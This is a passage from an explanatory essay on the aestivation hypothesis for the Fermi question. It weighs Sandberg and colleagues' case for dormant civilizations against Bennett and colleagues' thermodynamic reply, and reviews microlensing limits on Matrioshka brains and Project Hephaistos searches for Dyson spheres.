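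Bennett and colleagues also reject the claim that refrigeration necessarily wastes energy. An ideal refrigerator can run backward and recover the negentropy it used. A civilization that wants fewer errors can therefore cool its computers now instead of waiting for the universe to cool. Running slowly also saves negentropy, within limits. This favours starting early, because a civilization with a deadline can then spread its work over more time.

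The reply removes the reason to stay inactive while the universe cools, but much of the 2017 argument still holds. In the table, nearly all the erasures come late under the best strategies, and only 0.3 units out of 9,990 are free to use at any time. Real matter contains nuclear fuel, so much more is available to use early, but the cold matter that would absorb the entropy is at about 3 K or warmer today. A civilization that could retain its heat would still be able to do far more computation later.

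Storing the heat may be the hardest part. Unburned hydrogen keeps its energy without insulation, but a civilization that burns it now and plans to reuse the heat must insulate a vast amount of warm matter for tens or hundreds of billions of years. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they did not address. If those limits are severe, leaving the fuel unburned would again be the better choice, for a reason that neither paper develops.

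### What both sides leave out

Both arguments treat the background as an infinite bath. Bennett and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, because radiation in a finite volume has only a finite number of ways to carry heat away. If the bath is effectively finite, both the original argument and their reply could fail. The problem seems serious near the de Sitter temperature, because wavelengths there exceed 100 billion light years. It should matter much less at 10^-6 K, where the typical wavelength is about 3 km.

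They add that photons might have a tiny mass. A mass at the experimental upper limit of 10^-18 electronvolts would suppress thermal radiation below about 10^-14 K. This would rule out the third supercluster case as described, but would not affect the first two.

The best time for a civilization to use its energy depends on the cosmology. Sandberg and colleagues argue that if the horizon gave off no radiation, a civilization should wait until proton or black hole decay, or until its own heat matched that of the universe. If the expansion eventually tore all matter apart, it would have to use its energy before then, but they expect this to be far enough away that waiting would still be worthwhile. Both conclusions assume that the 2017 account of erasure is right.

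The 2017 authors do not appear to have published a reply to the 2019 objection. Sandberg and Manheim's 2021 paper cites neither side and describes error correction as using up a finite supply of "energy or negentropy", which fits either view. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg still said that once a computer's blank memory is full, erased bits leave it as heat. Bennett and colleagues would agree that every store eventually fills up, but they disagree with the 2017 paper about how much room is left.

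There seems to be little later discussion by others. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy?*, someone asked "Who was right?" Two answers did not examine the calculation. One deferred to Bennett's standing in thermodynamics. The other rejected aestivation on the grounds that the universe might tear itself apart in about 20 billion years, and that a civilization might need its results sooner to have any influence over that.

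## Whether waiting civilizations could explain why no aliens are seen

The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why humans see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Most answers are that nobody else exists, that others exist but are out of reach, or that they are here and humans fail to notice them. The aestivation hypothesis is an answer of the last kind. Even if waiting increases how much a civilization can compute, that doesn't show that one is waiting here.

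### The six assumptions

Sandberg and colleagues list what has to be true for the hypothesis to work:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can spread over large volumes of space and control what they find there.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some of them aestivate.
6. A dormant civilization is nearly invisible.

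The case for an early start rests on estimates of when planets formed. A lead of a billion years would be enough, because probes travelling at a third of the speed of light could cross a supercluster in that time. But an old planet may not have produced an old civilization, and nobody knows how often intelligence arises. Sandberg and colleagues add a probability argument based on the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers. This favours universes with very many observers, such as one where civilizations save their resources and then compute on a vast scale. But it would favour such universes almost regardless of what astronomers saw. The main rival principle, which counts only actual observers, suggests instead that humanity may not last long.

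The aestivation hypothesis assumes that civilizations can expand widely. Armstrong and Sandberg had argued in an earlier paper that one solar system could supply enough probes to reach nearly every other solar system in a large part of the visible universe. The probes would have to copy themselves, and nobody has built a machine that can do this in space. If such machines are impossible, distance keeps civilizations apart, which is a simpler explanation for why we see no aliens.

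The paper treats each civilization as a single agent. It argues that dangerous technologies eliminate civilizations that cannot restrain their own members, and that a plan fixed before the probes leave could still bind colonies that later lose contact. The weak point is how long every large faction must keep to the agreement without using resources early. The shortest useful wait in the previous section is nearly 200 billion years, and a message takes 326 million years to cross the territory.

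Defenders have an advantage because they have all their material at hand, while attackers must haul theirs across intergalactic space. However, attackers can converge on one point from every direction, so the outcome depends on the resources each side would need, which nobody can estimate. Defenders could also threaten to destroy whatever the attackers came to take. That would not deter attackers who wanted the resources destroyed, perhaps to prevent the defenders from using them to create suffering. The expansion of the universe eventually helps defenders by isolating typical galaxy clusters after about 120 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues concede that both coordination and defence are hard to judge.

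### Patience and guards

Aestivation can answer the Fermi question only if almost every civilization within view is dormant, because a single active one nearby could be visible. This is a stronger requirement than the fifth assumption appears to make.

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why advanced civilizations would discount the future very little. People discount partly because they may not live to enjoy a later reward, and a mature civilization has removed most of the dangers it faced. Impatient civilizations never start projects that take millions of years, so those that control superclusters are likely to be patient. A civilization that runs as software can also switch itself off, so the wait feels instant. It would miss little, because it would already have learned most of what it could learn from the present universe.

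A civilization that switches itself off will not grow impatient while it waits, but it could still lose its stored energy. The background temperature falls by only about 7 percent every billion years, so the value of a stored joule grows no faster than that. If the chance of losing the store is more than about one in 14 billion each year, the civilization will on average do better to use all its energy now. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the risk is low but do not estimate it.

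A younger civilization could arrive and use up the stars while the owners are dormant, so the owners have to leave guards. These would be automatic systems that watch the territory and stop anyone from wasting its resources, including impatient members of the owners' own civilization. The guards could be small and still last a very long time if they kept adding backup copies. They would also explain why no impatient civilization is visible, because they would enforce dormancy on everyone. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that guards might, for example, ban self-replicating probes meant for large-scale colonization.

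The simplest policy for guards would be to prevent new civilizations from arising, but humans exist, so any guards must tolerate young civilizations up to some point and then restrain them or let them join. If so, they should intervene when humanity tries to colonize space on a large scale. Nobody can yet test this prediction or distinguish guards that leave no trace from an absence of guards.

### What dormant owners should prevent

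The sixth assumption is easier to test. Owners who are saving matter should stop natural processes from wasting it wherever prevention would use up less than it saves. The table gives estimates by Sandberg and colleagues.

| Process | Size of the loss or gain | Visible sign of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight | A star radiates away about 0.07% of its mass | Enclosed or extinguished stars |
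| Formation of black holes | About 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars | Few heavy blue-white stars |
| Galaxy collisions | Avoiding one costs about 3.5% of a galaxy's mass | A source of 2 × 10^41 W for a billion years |
| Cosmic expansion | Gathering distant matter could multiply a supercluster's mass by up to about 2,700 | Intense radiation from whole galaxies |

They regard starlight as too small a loss to matter, provided that the owners can convert mass entirely into energy. Yet over its life a star like the Sun emits light equivalent to 1.35 × 10^27 kg, over 13 times the material Bradbury allowed for a complete Matrioshka brain. Collecting it would be worthwhile if the owners could store the energy. Owners who could only fuse hydrogen would lose a much larger share of their usable energy, roughly a seventh of what fusing all of a Sun-like star's hydrogen would release.

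To keep matter out of black holes, owners would have to stop very heavy stars from forming. The paper suggests seeding gas clouds with a hundred-thousandth of their mass in dust, so that they cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. But the Milky Way's gas is already about 1 percent dust and still forms heavy stars, so this method would probably fail here. Unless another method would take little effort, heavy stars are weak evidence about whether the galaxy has an owner.

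The collision figure appears to be wrong. A rocket that changes its speed by Δv keeps a fraction e^(−Δv/v) of its mass, where v is the exhaust speed. Galaxies have to change speed by 200 to 300 km/s to avoid each other. With an exhaust at the speed of light, as the paper assumes, that takes about 0.1 percent of the mass, not 3.5 percent. This correction lowers the power to about 6 × 10^39 W, which is still hundreds of times the Milky Way's light output.

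This correction makes the test stricter. Ordinary matter makes up less than 5 percent of a galaxy, and the rest is dark matter, which astronomers know only from its gravity. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that if only ordinary matter can serve as fuel, the manoeuvre would use up nearly all of it, so owners who value ordinary matter would let galaxies collide. But if the manoeuvre takes 0.1 percent of the total mass, it would use only about a fiftieth of the ordinary matter. Owners who value ordinary matter might then want to prevent collisions too, but astronomers see many galaxies colliding.

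Gathering distant matter offers by far the largest gain, a factor of 2,700 if probes travel out at nearly the speed of light and any kind of matter, including dark matter, can fuel the return journey. Only 7.7 percent of the reachable mass would arrive. If gas and dark matter cannot serve as fuel, the gain is about a hundred times smaller.

Astronomers have seen nothing like this, so Sandberg and colleagues infer that no one in the surveyed universe is trying to collect as much mass as possible in one connected region, and that civilizations that value the mass of dark matter halos are unlikely. Two kinds of aestivator remain possible. The first has no use for anything beyond its own galaxy or supercluster. The second spreads everywhere but does not mind when the expansion of the universe cuts its colonies off from one another, so it can use matter wherever it lies. The first kind is rather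 odd, because it would wait nearly 200 billion years to get more computation but ignore extra matter that would also provide more.

### Cold Matrioshka brains as dark matter

Bradbury suggested instead that Matrioshka brains already exist in large numbers and are active, but are too cold and dark for us to notice. He thought they might even account for dark matter.

Astronomers can detect heavy dark objects by gravitational microlensing. When one passes in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for a while. Mróz, Udalski and colleagues (2024), in *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo*, searched for such brightening in 20 years of data from the Polish survey OGLE, covering nearly 80 million stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. If all dark matter consisted of objects as heavy as the Sun, the survey should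 have detected 554 events, each lasting about 70 days. It found 13, and known stars and stellar remnants can explain all of them.

Objects of the Sun's mass can therefore make up at most 0.55 percent of dark matter, which would still allow about five billion of them around the Milky Way. A later OGLE study, *Microlensing optical depth, event rate, and limits on compact objects* (2025), added stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud. Together the surveys rule out compact objects from a hundred-millionth to a thousand times the Sun's mass as the main component of dark matter.

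Mróz and colleagues modelled each lens as a point, whereas a Matrioshka brain would be several AU wide. Their limits should still apply if the brain fits well inside the Einstein radius, the distance from the lens at which light passes when a background star is directly behind it. This radius is about 10 AU for a lens of the Sun's mass halfway to the Large Magellanic Cloud. A shell of 5 AU, the final size in Bradbury's plan, would therefore block almost none of the light that produces the brightening.

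The microlensing limits may not apply to lighter or larger systems. If the builders had removed nine tenths of the star's mass from the system, the Einstein radius would be only about 3 AU. The shell would then hide the background star for about two months instead of brightening it, so a search for brightenings would miss it. A 30 K shell around a star like the Sun would have a radius of about 170 AU and would hide stars for years. But if such systems made up all the dark matter, they would hide more than 10,000 of OGLE's stars at any moment, which would be hard to overlook in 20 years of data.

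The amount and age of dark matter are a stronger objection. In the inventory by Sandberg and colleagues, a supercluster contains about a hundred times as much dark matter as stars, and more than five times as much as all ordinary matter. The cosmic background radiation also shows that dark matter was present before the first stars formed. Matrioshka brains therefore cannot be most of the dark matter, though small numbers of them may exist. The same evidence counts against an aside by Bennett and colleagues suggesting that a powerful civilization might convert ordinary matter into dark matter to keep it from being wasted.

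### Searches for waste heat

A star with a partial Dyson sphere would look slightly dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in about five million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years). It combined data from the Gaia satellite, which measures the distances of stars, with data from two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE.

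WISE detected about 320,000 of the stars at both of its longer wavelengths, 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson spheres, and 11,243 of the stars fitted a model well. A neural network removed stars inside glowing clouds of gas and dust, and further checks removed young stars and weak signals. The team inspected the remaining 368 by eye and found that 328 were blends of two or more sources. Only seven stars survived, labelled A to G, and all are small red stars called M dwarfs.

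The team warned that it was too early to attribute the excess heat to Dyson spheres. WISE images are so blurred that a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like part of it, and the team expected about two such chance alignments in its sample.

Later studies have strengthened this explanation. Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, which an ordinary M dwarf would rarely produce. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the seven stars and three similar ones, H to J, are normal mature M dwarfs, so the heat is unlikely to come from a young star's dusty disk.

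The clearest result comes from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, the star contributes only about 2 percent of the light in D and 10 percent in E. A Dyson sphere would be less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, so it would appear as a single point with its star.

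Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light is centred on the stars. They report that earlier radio images showed that G's excess infrared light comes from an active galaxy more than five arcseconds away. They found significant evidence of contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence in A and marginal evidence in F. They found no obvious sign of contamination in D, although the Webb telescope shows a galaxy there, so finding no contamination in the older data is only weak evidence for a Dyson sphere. None of the original seven remains a strong candidate, but A and F still need sharper images.

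The search could detect only spheres between 100 and 700 K that intercept at least a tenth of their star's light, and it rejected stars whose light varies strongly. It would have missed a finished Matrioshka brain because it needed visible starlight to measure distances. An outer shell at 30 K would also glow mostly at about 100 micrometres, far beyond the range of WISE. Earlier searches looked for complete spheres in far-infrared data, and others looked for galaxies full of them. According to Suazo and colleagues, none produced a strong candidate.

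Aestivators use almost no energy, so such searches cannot find them. The lack of detections is equally consistent with a guarded region and an empty one. A confirmed Dyson sphere would count against the hypothesis, because the guards should have prevented anyone from using a star's energy so early.

### Why early owners should be visible

The 2019 reply to the aestivation paper undermines the fifth assumption, because a civilization that does not yet control all the matter within reach gains nothing by staying inactive. Any hot object outside its control leaks heat into the background, and that heat is lost for good. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilization an extra reason to seize matter early, including inert matter, which can serve as walls for the insulated boxes described in the previous section. The argument applies to anything that uses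 negentropy, including civilizations with no special interest in computation.

Such a civilization might not show up in infrared searches, because with ideal equipment it could put its entropy into stores that it controls and radiate very little. But it could not leave its stars shining into empty space, although Bennett and colleagues joke that it might preserve a few as "a grand public art project". Astronomers see billions of apparently untouched stars in the Milky Way and its neighbours, so probably no civilization that follows this reasoning controls this region.

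Sandberg and colleagues could reply that starlight carries away only 0.07 percent of a star's mass. This is a reasonable defence if captured energy must be stored for 200 billion years, but a weaker one if Bennett and colleagues are right, because a civilization could then use the light as it arrives and lose nothing later. Distant galaxies provide weaker evidence because their light left them up to billions of years ago and would not show a civilization that has taken them over since.
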